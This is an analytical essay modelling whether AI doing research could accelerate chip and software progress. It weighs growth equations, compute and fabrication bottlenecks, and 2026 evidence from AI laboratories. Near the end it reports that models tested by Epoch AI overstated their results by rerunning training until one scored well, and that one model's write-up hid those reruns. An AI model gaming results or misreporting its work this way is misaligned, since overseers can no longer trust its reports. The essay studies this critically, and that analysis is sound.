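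As in Solomonoff's model, growth is at first unchanged if AI researchers replace a human community of the same size, and doubles if they join it. The very low rate of 1.3% a year comes from measuring software quality in years of research, which makes past progress look linear. If the same AI took over chip research, it would match a field that improves its product by 35% a year.

*Why AI may not foom* argues that the growth of a self-improving AI depends on how quickly the work gets harder. If each doubling in quality takes twice as much work as the last, the doubling time stays constant. If the work more than doubles, growth slows down, and if it less than doubles, growth speeds up. By this test, growth in chips would easily speed up, since each doubling took only 14% more effort. However, the post is about AI software and treats Moore's law as an outlier. It suggests that intelligence may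 have many different parts, in which case improving one of them does little for the whole.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's proportionality thesis concerns how intelligent the researchers are. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) sets out Good's argument as a chain of systems, each of which designs a more intelligent successor. Every step in the chain depends on the thesis, because a system 10% more intelligent than its designer must be able to design one 10% more intelligent than itself.

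The thesis might fail because intelligence has an upper limit or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers. Returns might also diminish. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain, then a 2.5% gain, and so on, the total gain would be only about 21%. Whether the thesis holds also depends partly on how intelligence is measured, because an argument that works for one measure can fail for its logarithm.

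In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers calls the thesis "the key issue" and regrets that none of them concentrated on it. He also repeats a parody suggested by a teacher. If we could train a "superteacher" better than any existing teacher, that person could train even better ones, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this, partly because a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Chalmers thinks that AI design may be different, but offers no measurement.

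The hardware models do not need the proportionality thesis. Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion" like Solomonoff's, and either could happen without the other. Suppose researchers produce chips that run them twice as fast every two subjective years, and each generation is also more intelligent than the last. If the gains in intelligence halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the researchers never become more than about 21% more intelligent, but their speed still doubles after two years, then after one, then after six months.

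## What could stop more or smarter researchers from raising the rate

If AI researchers run on the chips they design, the research equation implies that the growth rate rises without limit within a few years. But the calculation leaves out the need for test wafers and lithography machines, and the months a factory takes to process silicon. It also assumes that doubling computing power doubles research. Correcting some of these simplifications would cap the predicted growth rate, while correcting others would only delay its rise.

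### When extra researchers lack equipment

Suppose a laboratory hires more engineers but buys no more equipment for making test chips. The engineers can plan each test more carefully or replace some tests with simulations, so they may still get more done. Substitutability, σ, measures how well this works. Economists often combine the two inputs like this:

research effort = (½ × L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × E^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

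L is the number of researchers and E is the amount of equipment. Both start at 1, where the two factors of ½ make them equally important. When σ is exactly 1, research effort is the square root of L × E. The table shows what happens if the laboratory adds only researchers.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
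| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

If σ is below 1, there is a ceiling on research effort. At 0.5, even unlimited researchers only double it. As with any one-time rise in effort, the faster growth would be temporary. In the long run, effort could grow only as fast as the equipment:

growth rate of A = r × growth rate of E

If equipment grew 6.7% a year, as research effort did between 1971 and 2014, and r is 5.2, growth would return to 35% a year (a logarithmic rate). Equipment therefore caps the rate, unless the engineers find ways to do without it or build it faster.

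The cap also depends on which input is scarce. A shortage of computing power would not stop researchers who design chips, because the number of researchers and their computing power would grow together as chips improve. A shortage of test wafers or lithography machines could stop them, because better chips don't by themselves increase the supply of either.

### What AI laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research, where the equipment is computing power for experiments. They had 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. When computing gets cheaper relative to salaries, a firm that wants to keep its costs down buys more computing per employee. The more easily computing replaces staff, the further the firm shifts:

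computing power per employee ∝ (salary / price of computing)^σ

The estimated σ was 2.58, meaning that computing power per employee rose about sixfold each time computing halved in price relative to salaries. This suggests that computing power and employees replace each other easily.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, so they replaced raw computing power with the number of such experiments a laboratory can run. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

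The answers differ because the largest models grew so fast. Computing became much cheaper, but each experiment at the frontier needed so much more of it that its cost rose faster than salaries. The laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on computing, so they probably had no good replacement for it.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate falls from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently. They describe that result as qualitatively similar, but their conclusion depends on whether the estimate is above or below 1.

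They ask whether AI software could improve explosively with a fixed amount of computing power. They write the difficulty of research as an exponent φ, which equals 1 − β in the notation used here. Their conditions for explosive growth then become:

- **σ above 1:** λ must exceed β, so r must exceed 1.
- **σ equal to 1:** r times the weight of researchers in the formula must exceed 1. With a weight of ½, r must exceed 2.
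- **σ below 1:** β must be negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software advances.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because it would mean that even a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion. So a software explosion is possible if σ is 2.58 but practically ruled out if σ is near zero.

Researchers could ease the shortage of computing power by learning from smaller experiments. If an experiment a thousandth of the usual size were just as informative, the same computers could run a thousand times as many. If σ were zero, this would raise the ceiling a thousandfold but not remove it.

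### The time each generation takes

In the equations for AI researchers, progress is continuous, so any improvement in chips immediately produces slightly more research. In reality, somebody has to design, make and install each new generation of chips first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time taken to complete this loop once the "generation time".

Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if infinitely many generations fit in before that date. Generation times must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. For example, if the first generation takes 2 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take 4 years. But generation times of 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit. The table applies this test to imaginary lines of chips.

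| Generation time | Improvement per generation | Total improvement after eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Always 2 years | Always twofold | 16-fold |
| Always 2 years | 2-fold, 4-fold, 16-fold, 256-fold | 33,000-fold |
| 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months (2 years divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 …) | Always twofold | 1 billion-fold |
| Halves each time, but never falls below 3 months | Always twofold | 2 million-fold |
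| Halves each time without limit | Always twofold | Infinite after 4 years |

In the second and third rows, growth eventually outruns every exponential but never reaches infinity. This is the normal result of accelerating growth when hardware improves in separate generations, but continuous equations produce it only in a few special cases. In the second row, the doubling time even approaches zero, because the improvements get larger while each generation still takes two years. A shrinking doubling time therefore does not prove that growth will reach infinity.

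*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes something like the fourth row as quite plausible. Growth accelerates while AI systems shorten the loop, then settles at a new constant rate (16-fold a year in the table) once they can't shorten it any further. Growth could also be dramatic without becoming infinite, since researchers who worked ten times as fast would make a decade's progress every year.

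### How long a chip takes

Chips take months to make. Wafer processing took about three months for TSMC's 5-nanometre chips and takes much longer for its 3-nanometre ones, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The trade association ECIA says that final assembly and testing can add four to eight weeks. Even if AI systems designed a chip instantly, they couldn't run on it for at least four or five months.

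In practice, designing a chip also takes a long time. TSMC says its customers now start working with it at least two to three years in advance, according to the industry site SemiWiki. New designs usually need several revisions, and SemiAnalysis notes that each one adds months and requires a new set of masks. Trial production on a new manufacturing process generally starts a year before mass production.

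Factories take the longest. According to SemiWiki, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts that a factory takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and another one to two years to reach full output. A new generation of chips doesn't always need a new factory, though. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reports that TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips.

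The time between chip generations has also been getting longer. TSMC used to introduce a new process every 18 to 24 months, but AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update* put the gap at about two and a half years for the 3-nanometre process and about three years for the one after it. The industry can introduce processes this often only because it starts work on the next one before the previous one is in full production. Even with this overlap, AI researchers would have to wait years to benefit from any particular improvement.

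One can add this delay to the research equation by letting the number of AI researchers depend on the chips in use instead of the best design in the laboratory:

growth rate of A = 0.35 × (level of chips in use)^λ × A^(−β)

The table uses λ = 1 and β = 0.19. It assumes that chips had been improving 35% a year before AI systems took over the research, so better ones were already on the way. The chips in use again start at level 1.

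| Years since AI systems took over | No delay | One-year delay | Three-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 81% | 62% | 59% |
| 3 | 231% | 92% | 74% |
| 6 | infinite after 3.5 years | about 1,000% | 187% |

A fixed delay prevents the equation from reaching infinity in a finite time, but growth still accelerates. With a three-year delay, chips get 33 times better between years three and six, and more than 80,000 times better in the three years after that. It is hard to believe that anyone could design a chip 80,000 times better without first building and testing the ones in between.

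If engineers have to see each generation working before they can design the next, and each is at most twice as good as the last, then the generation time caps the rate. At four to five months per generation, chips could improve five- to eightfold a year, far faster than Moore's law. But a new manufacturing process needs many rounds of test wafers. If it took eight rounds of three months each, one after another, a doubling would take two years, however fast the researchers thought. If they could cut this to four rounds by choosing their tests better, a doubling would take one year.

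It may also be possible to shorten each round. Wafers spend most of their time in a factory waiting in queues, according to the engineering site EmbeddedRelated, so physics and chemistry account for only part of the delay. The Japanese manufacturer Rapidus promises to process urgent batches of 2-nanometre chips in 15 days, according to the trade magazine Bits&Chips. A factory can't prioritise every batch, but it could prioritise a few test wafers. Eight rounds of 15 days would take only four months.

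Chen (2026), in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, forecasts that development times could fall to a third of their current length even if research spending stays roughly flat. He reports that teams now often fix design problems in days when it used to take weeks. If chips doubled in performance every eight months instead of every two years, they would improve 183% a year instead of 41%. But the growth rate would rise only once, rather than continuing to increase.

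### Do better chips make abler researchers?

CITP's chess example, by the computer scientist Ed Felten, concerns a different step in the loop. Computers and algorithms improved exponentially, but Elo ratings rose only linearly. Felten calculates that if machines' ability to design other machines grew only with the logarithm of their intelligence, intelligence at time T would be roughly proportional to T × log T. In the research equation, this would be like β exceeding λ by almost 1, whereas with the values for chips used above, λ exceeds β by 0.81.

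In a follow-up post, CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten responds to the objection that the Elo scale is logarithmic. He agrees that one could convert the ratings into a measure that grows exponentially and makes the same predictions about who wins. But he considers Elo more natural, partly because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide.

That doesn't measure how much research a system can do, though it is a reasonable way to rank chess players. The two measures of the same chess record have very different implications for chips. Programs gained about 50 points a year, which multiplies their odds against a fixed opponent by 1.33. Felten estimates that computing power grew 60% a year and says algorithms improved at a similar rate. The odds therefore rose roughly with the 0.31 power of the combined improvement in computing power and algorithms.

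If research effort rose with the 0.31 power of chip performance, growth would still accelerate, because 0.31 is more than the β of 0.19. Chip performance in the equation would reach infinity after about 24 years instead of 3.5. If effort rose with the logarithm of chip performance, as Elo ratings do, growth would eventually slow down. For example, if effort rose in proportion to chip performance at the very start and followed the logarithm from there, growth would peak at about 82% a year, when chips were about 70 times as good, and then decline. So returns like those in chess could delay the acceleration or cap the rate, depending on which measure corresponds to research.

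Felten also points out that chess has a ceiling under either measure, because nobody can play better than perfectly. He cites research by Ken Regan that puts perfect play at a rating of around 3600, only about 200 points above one of the best programs of the time. Researchers' ability might have a ceiling too, but better chips could still run more AI researchers, or run them faster.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

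Unlike chess, which is a single task, research consists of many tasks, and AI systems can do only some of them. In the October 2026 paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work an AI system does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do.

Suppose AI systems do 90% of the work at no cost, and people must do the rest. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, output can rise at most tenfold, when all the people have moved to the remaining 10%. Making the AI systems more efficient doesn't raise that limit. Now suppose AI systems can do every task, but the available computers can run only as many of them as there are human researchers. Output can then at most double, even if the systems become more capable.

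Tadepalli's model has a separate return for each kind of progress, and growth keeps accelerating only if the smaller of the two exceeds 1:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Here η is how fast efficiency rises as AI technology advances, and μ is how fast the share of human-only tasks shrinks. If A measures efficiency itself, η is 1 and the efficiency returns equal r. In this model σ is how easily one research task can replace another, rather than how easily researchers can replace equipment.

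Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07, because each year AI software became about 2.5 times as efficient while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. The estimate of 3.45 for capability returns relies on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Since 2023, the length of the tasks that the best systems can complete in half of their attempts has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and converts it into a share of research tasks, using assumptions about how long such tasks usually take.

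These estimates are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases, and the return to efficiency was the smaller of the two in 80% of cases. Better data on how fast efficiency improves would reduce the uncertainty more than better data on everything else combined. The model holds computing power for AI researchers fixed and leaves out computing power for experiments, so a low σ like the one Whitfill and Wu found could still prevent an acceleration.

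In chips, capability would probably limit progress more than efficiency would. Better chips make AI researchers cheaper to run, and with an r of about 5 the efficiency condition is easy to meet. But a better chip doesn't by itself let an AI system repair a lithography machine or do anything else it couldn't do before. If some essential tasks still needed people, and the share of such tasks stopped shrinking, research effort would reach a ceiling and growth would eventually slow. If AI systems gradually took over those tasks too, the need for people would only delay the acceleration.

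### The route that needs no new chips

AI systems can also improve their own software, so that the same chips can run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, without anyone having to build a factory. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether software improvements alone could create an accelerating feedback loop.

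They explain the condition with an imaginary AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same computers can then run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the three doublings instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the software's efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months.

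The dividing line is again a twofold increase in work per doubling, or an r of 1. Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. When research effort grows steadily, this is the same as λ/β. They collected estimates from several fields:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | 1.1 |
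| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical constraints | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The estimate for image recognition has the best data, but it still ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. Most of these figures measure only efficiency, but software progress also makes AI systems more capable, and improvements made after the main training run add to the gains. Eth and Davidson therefore settle on a range of about 1 to 4 for AI software. They compare this with Davidson's earlier estimates of about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for GPUs, which they think may be somewhat too high.

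These estimates come from years when computing power grew quickly. Researchers could run more experiments each year, and some new algorithms worked only on larger computers. If computing power stopped growing, they would lose both advantages. But more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Weighing these points, Eth and Davidson lower their range to about 0.5 to 2. This range is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it includes values above and below 1.

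With λ = 1, each doubling of software takes 35% longer than the last if r is 0.7, and 37% less time if r is 3. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about 30-fold in just under a year, and progress then continues to slow.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden made a more detailed estimate in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from the 1.4 for image recognition and raise it to about 4 to account for greater capability and improvements after training. They then lower it to 3 because the number of experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer exploit ever larger computers. They also expect easy improvements to run out before AI systems can do all the research, which lowers the estimate to 1.2. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6.

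This 1.2 already includes a penalty for fixed computing power. Davidson and Houlden assume a σ of 1 and give researchers' thinking and computing power for experiments weights of ½ each. Their λ of 0.6 and β of 0.25 give a λ/β of 2.4, which the weight of ½ on thinking reduces to 1.2. If σ were below 1, the penalty would grow as AI researchers multiplied, and the acceleration would stop even with a λ/β of 2.4.

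Software also has a generation time, because training a new AI system can take months. Eth and Davidson think this would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could cut training time to a third and use the remaining factor of ten to make the system larger. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their model, the results hardly changed. The probability that better software alone would produce at least three years of AI progress in one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without. But their model assumes that training speeds up whenever progress does. If training could never take less than, say, a week, software progress could still become very fast, but its growth rate would stop rising unless each new system brought a larger improvement than the last.

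## What has happened as AI does more of the research

By 2026 AI systems were arranging components on chips, designing parts of circuits and doing much of the programming at AI companies. Their work provides some direct evidence on whether using AI to do research speeds up progress, though most of that evidence comes from companies that sell AI.

### Arranging the parts of a chip

Engineers designing a chip must decide where to put its large blocks, which are mostly memory. A good arrangement, or floorplan, keeps the wires short, which saves power and lets signals arrive sooner. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, trained an AI system at Google to place the blocks one at a time. They reported that in under six hours it produced floorplans as good as or better than those of Google's engineers, who needed months. Google later named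 the system AlphaChip.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues could not reproduce the advantage in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They rebuilt the missing parts of Google's released code and ran it on public circuit designs. Simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes and mostly keeps the improvements, usually scored better. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at the software company Synopsys, reached a similarly negative conclusion in a 2024 review.

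Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that AlphaChip is supposed to be pre-trained on earlier chips before it is used on a new one, whereas Cheng and colleagues had trained it from scratch, with a twentieth as many processes gathering experience and half as many GPUs. Both sides could be right about their own tests, since AlphaChip may do worse than simulated annealing on public designs without pre-training and still do well on Google's chips with it. Outsiders can't check the results on Google's chips because the designs are secret.

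Google did keep using AlphaChip for its TPU, the company's own AI chip. In 2024 it published these figures:

| TPU | Announced | Blocks that AlphaChip arranged | Wire length compared with engineers' floorplans |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | August 2023 | 10 | 3.2% shorter |
| v5p | December 2023 | 15 | 4.5% shorter |
| Trillium | May 2024 | 25 | 6.2% shorter |

Each saving is relative to engineers working on the same chip, so one can't multiply the savings together. A constant saving would make chips better but wouldn't make them improve faster, so only the rise from 3.2% to 6.2% adds to growth. Even if performance rose in proportion as wires got shorter, which is too generous an assumption, the full 6.2% would equal about two months of progress at the rate of Moore's law.

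Suppose a chip takes 30 months to develop, and the rest of the project has to wait two of those months for floorplanning. Doing the floorplanning instantly would shorten the project to 28 months, which would make progress about 7% faster. The gain is smaller if other engineers can keep working in the meantime.

### Writing and checking circuits

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, is an agent that repeatedly rewrites a piece of code and keeps the versions that score best. Google's engineers gave it the description of an already heavily optimised arithmetic circuit in the TPU. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits, which saves area and power. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google planned to use the change in an upcoming chip.

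However, the white paper on AlphaEvolve mentions that ordinary design software found the same improvement independently at a later step. The finished chip would therefore probably have been just as small without AlphaEvolve. Its contributions to software are easier to measure. One cut the time it takes to train Google's Gemini models by 1%, about the improvement that Moore's law provides in 11 days.

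OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a similar experience in a podcast in October 2025. He said OpenAI's models had found large savings in area on a chip it was designing with Broadcom. He thought human designers could have found all of them. Usually the experts already had the idea about twenty places down their list and would have needed another month to get to it. By his account, using the models was like having more engineers rather than better ones. That still helps when a design has a deadline, because the ideas at the bottom of the list would otherwise go unused.

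By August 2026 OpenAI had performance measurements from its own Jalapeño chip. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes a cycle in which better chips and models lead to better products, which bring in more demand and more data for improving the system. This feedback loop would operate even if people did all of the chip design.

Some newer agents attempt much more of the work. In March 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that its agent, Design Conductor, had turned a 219-word specification into the complete layout of a small processor in 12 hours. The layout was for an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, which no factory uses, and the processor was about as fast as a cheap laptop chip from around 2011. Engineers have published many designs for similar small processors, so the agent had plenty of examples to learn from. The result shows that an agent can complete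 all the stages of a simple design without help, but not how much time it would save on a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

The design-software company Cadence advertises up to tenfold gains in productivity from ChipStack, an agent released in February 2026 that writes circuit descriptions and tests. Verification takes about half of project time, so making all of it ten times as fast would make whole projects 1.8 times as fast. Siemens EDA's 2026 survey shows no such gain across the industry yet, but many firms surveyed had probably only just started using agents, so the next few surveys will be more informative.

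New AI chips have been arriving more often, but this is weak evidence for an effect of AI tools. Nvidia switched from a new generation every two years to one every year in 2024. Google announced a new TPU every year from 2016 to 2018, before AlphaChip existed, then none until 2021, and it returned to yearly announcements from 2023 to 2025. Once demand for AI chips took off, both companies could also afford several design teams working in parallel, which could explain the faster schedule.

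Meanwhile, TSMC has been taking longer between new manufacturing processes, and the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown no faster recently than over the whole period since 2016. AlphaChip, AlphaEvolve and the newer agents all work on chip design, so the transistor count, which depends mainly on manufacturing, would be a poor measure of their effect.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

AI laboratories have handed far more of their research to AI than chip makers have. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August the company's coding agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day that a person in the research organisation worked. Before June, the agents ran for fewer hours than people worked.

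If a day of an agent's work were as good as a day of a researcher's, research effort would have been about four times what the human staff alone could provide, but OpenAI doesn't claim that the two are equal. It says that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but that the overall pace probably won't keep up with measures like this one. If an agent's day were worth a tenth of a researcher's, agents would add 31% to research effort, and progress would be 18% faster with the duplication parameter of 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden use for AI research. The figure of a tenth is invented, but it illustrates how a laboratory could use many agents without much effect on its results.

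A more useful measure is how often the agents succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

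The rise from 23% to 46% may have mattered more than it seems. If a researcher gives an agent a task she could do herself in three hours, she might spend an hour explaining it and checking the result, and she still has to do the work herself if the agent fails.

- **With a 23% success rate,** this takes 3.3 hours on average, longer than doing the task without an agent.
- **With a 46% success rate,** it takes 2.6 hours, a saving of 13%.

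With these numbers, agents would have been a waste of time in March and useful by October. In practice, researchers can often save part of a failed attempt, and they can choose which tasks to delegate. Choosing tasks also makes the success rates hard to compare over time. As people learn what agents are good at, they will give them more suitable tasks, which raises the rate, but they may also try harder tasks once the easier ones work reliably, which lowers it.

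Success rates varied widely by task, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. These bottlenecks correspond to the ceiling in Tadepalli's model. Agents also produced very little text on high-level planning, but the amount of text is a poor measure of importance here, since a decision about what to work on next may take one sentence.

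Researchers evidently find the agents worth using. At list prices, the median researcher's use cost more than $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 by the November report. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to $23,000 a day for heavy users. But researchers don't pay these bills themselves, and OpenAI runs its own models for less than the list price.

### A steady index at Google DeepMind

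OpenAI's figures describe research activity. Google DeepMind also looked at the outcome, using an internal index of its AI models' capabilities. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. The index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributes to more computing power and organisational investment.

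The share of Google's new code written by AI rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and then to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Google also finished one complicated code migration six times faster than a year earlier. But if researchers used to spend a quarter of their time writing code, having AI write all of it instantly would make them at most a third faster. At DeepMind, a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, so the gain must have been smaller.

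A model released in October is also the product of research done many months earlier, when agents were much weaker. OpenAI's agents did not work more hours than its staff until June. If DeepMind's use of agents grew on a similar schedule, most of the effect would show up in models that had not come out yet.

*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He used the term to mean AI helping to build its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he was speaking to the *Financial Times* and did not claim that the process runs without people.

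His statement doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. AI help could be a major factor in progress that continues at its usual pace, just as hiring was a major factor in keeping Moore's law steady. He was also talking partly about the release schedule. DeepMind released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but they are variants of one generation that trade speed against depth differently, so the schedule is weak evidence about the generation time. The later models may still have been above the trend because of AI help. Index scores for all four would be better evidence on that than an interview.

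### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR, whose task-length measurements Tadepalli used, came to a different conclusion about another laboratory, Anthropic. According to METR's November assessment, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration.

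This is the best evidence so far that AI researchers can change the pace of a technology. If AI accounts for 60% of the acceleration, for instance, Anthropic's progress would be twice as fast as before with AI and 1.4 times as fast without it. But the share attributed to AI is a judgement, and a laboratory that is also getting more computing power and staff would probably speed up anyway.

The assessment relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests on one scale. The scale is logarithmic, like Elo ratings in chess, so a line twice as steep means the odds of success grew exponentially at twice the rate. The index doesn't measure how much research the models can do.

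Mowshowitz points out that a naive extrapolation leads to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year, and that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But the data are not enough to support the extrapolation, because a period at one speed followed by a period at twice that speed is compatible with either a single jump or continuing acceleration. Nagy and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a century of data on computing. A jump might come from one model good enough to be worth delegating to. In the research equation, the effect of that jump would then fade unless later models kept adding to research effort.

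The results for Anthropic and DeepMind may also differ less than they appear to. If DeepMind's index is about as imprecise as METR's estimate, it could easily miss a speed-up of 20 or 30%, though probably not a doubling that had lasted a year.

### The same task with better AI

METR has tried something like Yudkowsky's thought experiment about computers in sealed boxes, but with better AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight working hours to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, which made them about 1.8 times as fast.

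Everyone in the pilot worked on the same task, so rising difficulty cannot hide the benefit of better AI, as it can in a capability index. Models were assigned at random, so the better researchers could not have chosen the better model. But the pilot was small, and its task had one easily measured goal. If tasks like it take up a quarter of a researcher's time, doing them 1.8 times as fast speeds up the whole job by only 12 or 13%. The pilot also compared two AI models, so the speedup over working without AI is probably larger than 1.8 times.

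Agents do worse when success is harder to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents worked on questions that researchers had already investigated but whose findings were not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. This limits what one can infer from OpenAI's success rates and METR's pilot, because both concern tasks that somebody had already defined well.

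### Asking AI to rediscover a method

Epoch AI tested AI models on the whole research process, from having an idea to showing that it works. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, chose a recent paper on SDPO, a technique in which an AI model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

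On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and when training times were similar it achieved only 15%. Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. Owen (2026), the full report of the same title, puts Fable 5's gain at 2%, so close to zero that Owen and Bye describe the method as a failure.

Both models also overstated their results. When they made no progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeated runs at all. A person therefore has to check everything, and the amount of checking grows with the number of agents. A laboratory that ran a thousand such agents might get mostly misleading reports.

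Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments failed. So the agents had trouble implementing good ideas as well as thinking of them.

The target was hard, though, because Epoch AI chose a paper that had succeeded, and most research projects don't lead to a method this good. A human team that had never heard of SDPO might also have failed with 3,000 hours of GPU time. Giving several such teams the same task would show how far behind the agents are. The experiment covers one discovery and a few models, and Owen and Bye say that models from a year earlier would have done much worse.

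This result and METR's pilot suggest that in 2026 AI was good at speeding up work that a person directs but poor at replacing that person. The laboratories were therefore closer to the slow-start model, in which growth can stay nearly constant for years, than to the model in which AI does all the research from the first day.

### Why an index can stay steady

DeepMind's steady index could mean that AI help has little effect on research. It could also mean that the help is effective but only makes up for improvements getting harder to find, or that researchers can't use more help without more computing power. The index alone fits all three explanations, which have very different implications for what better AI would do next.

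The easiest check is to compare the index with the other inputs. Tadepalli estimated that research staff at AI laboratories had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Suppose a laboratory's staff grew only 1.5-fold one year, but its computing power grew as usual and its models improved at the normal pace. If the old relationship held, something must have multiplied the staff's work by 1.6, and AI help would be the obvious candidate. If staff grew 2.4-fold as usual, a steady index would suggest that AI had added little, or that difficulty had begun to rise faster. DeepMind could do this calculation with its own records.

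Counting experiments would help too. OpenAI's November report covers the number of experiments, how researchers divide their time and the company's own version of the ECI. If researchers run twice as many experiments and the index rises no faster, each experiment contributes half as much as before, which suggests that progress has become harder or the experiments have become worse. If agents write the code for experiments much faster but the number of experiments doesn't rise, computing power is probably the limit. In September OpenAI reported a record number of experiments per researcher, but its computing power had also grown a lot, so one would have to divide the number of experiments by computing power to see whether agents made a difference.

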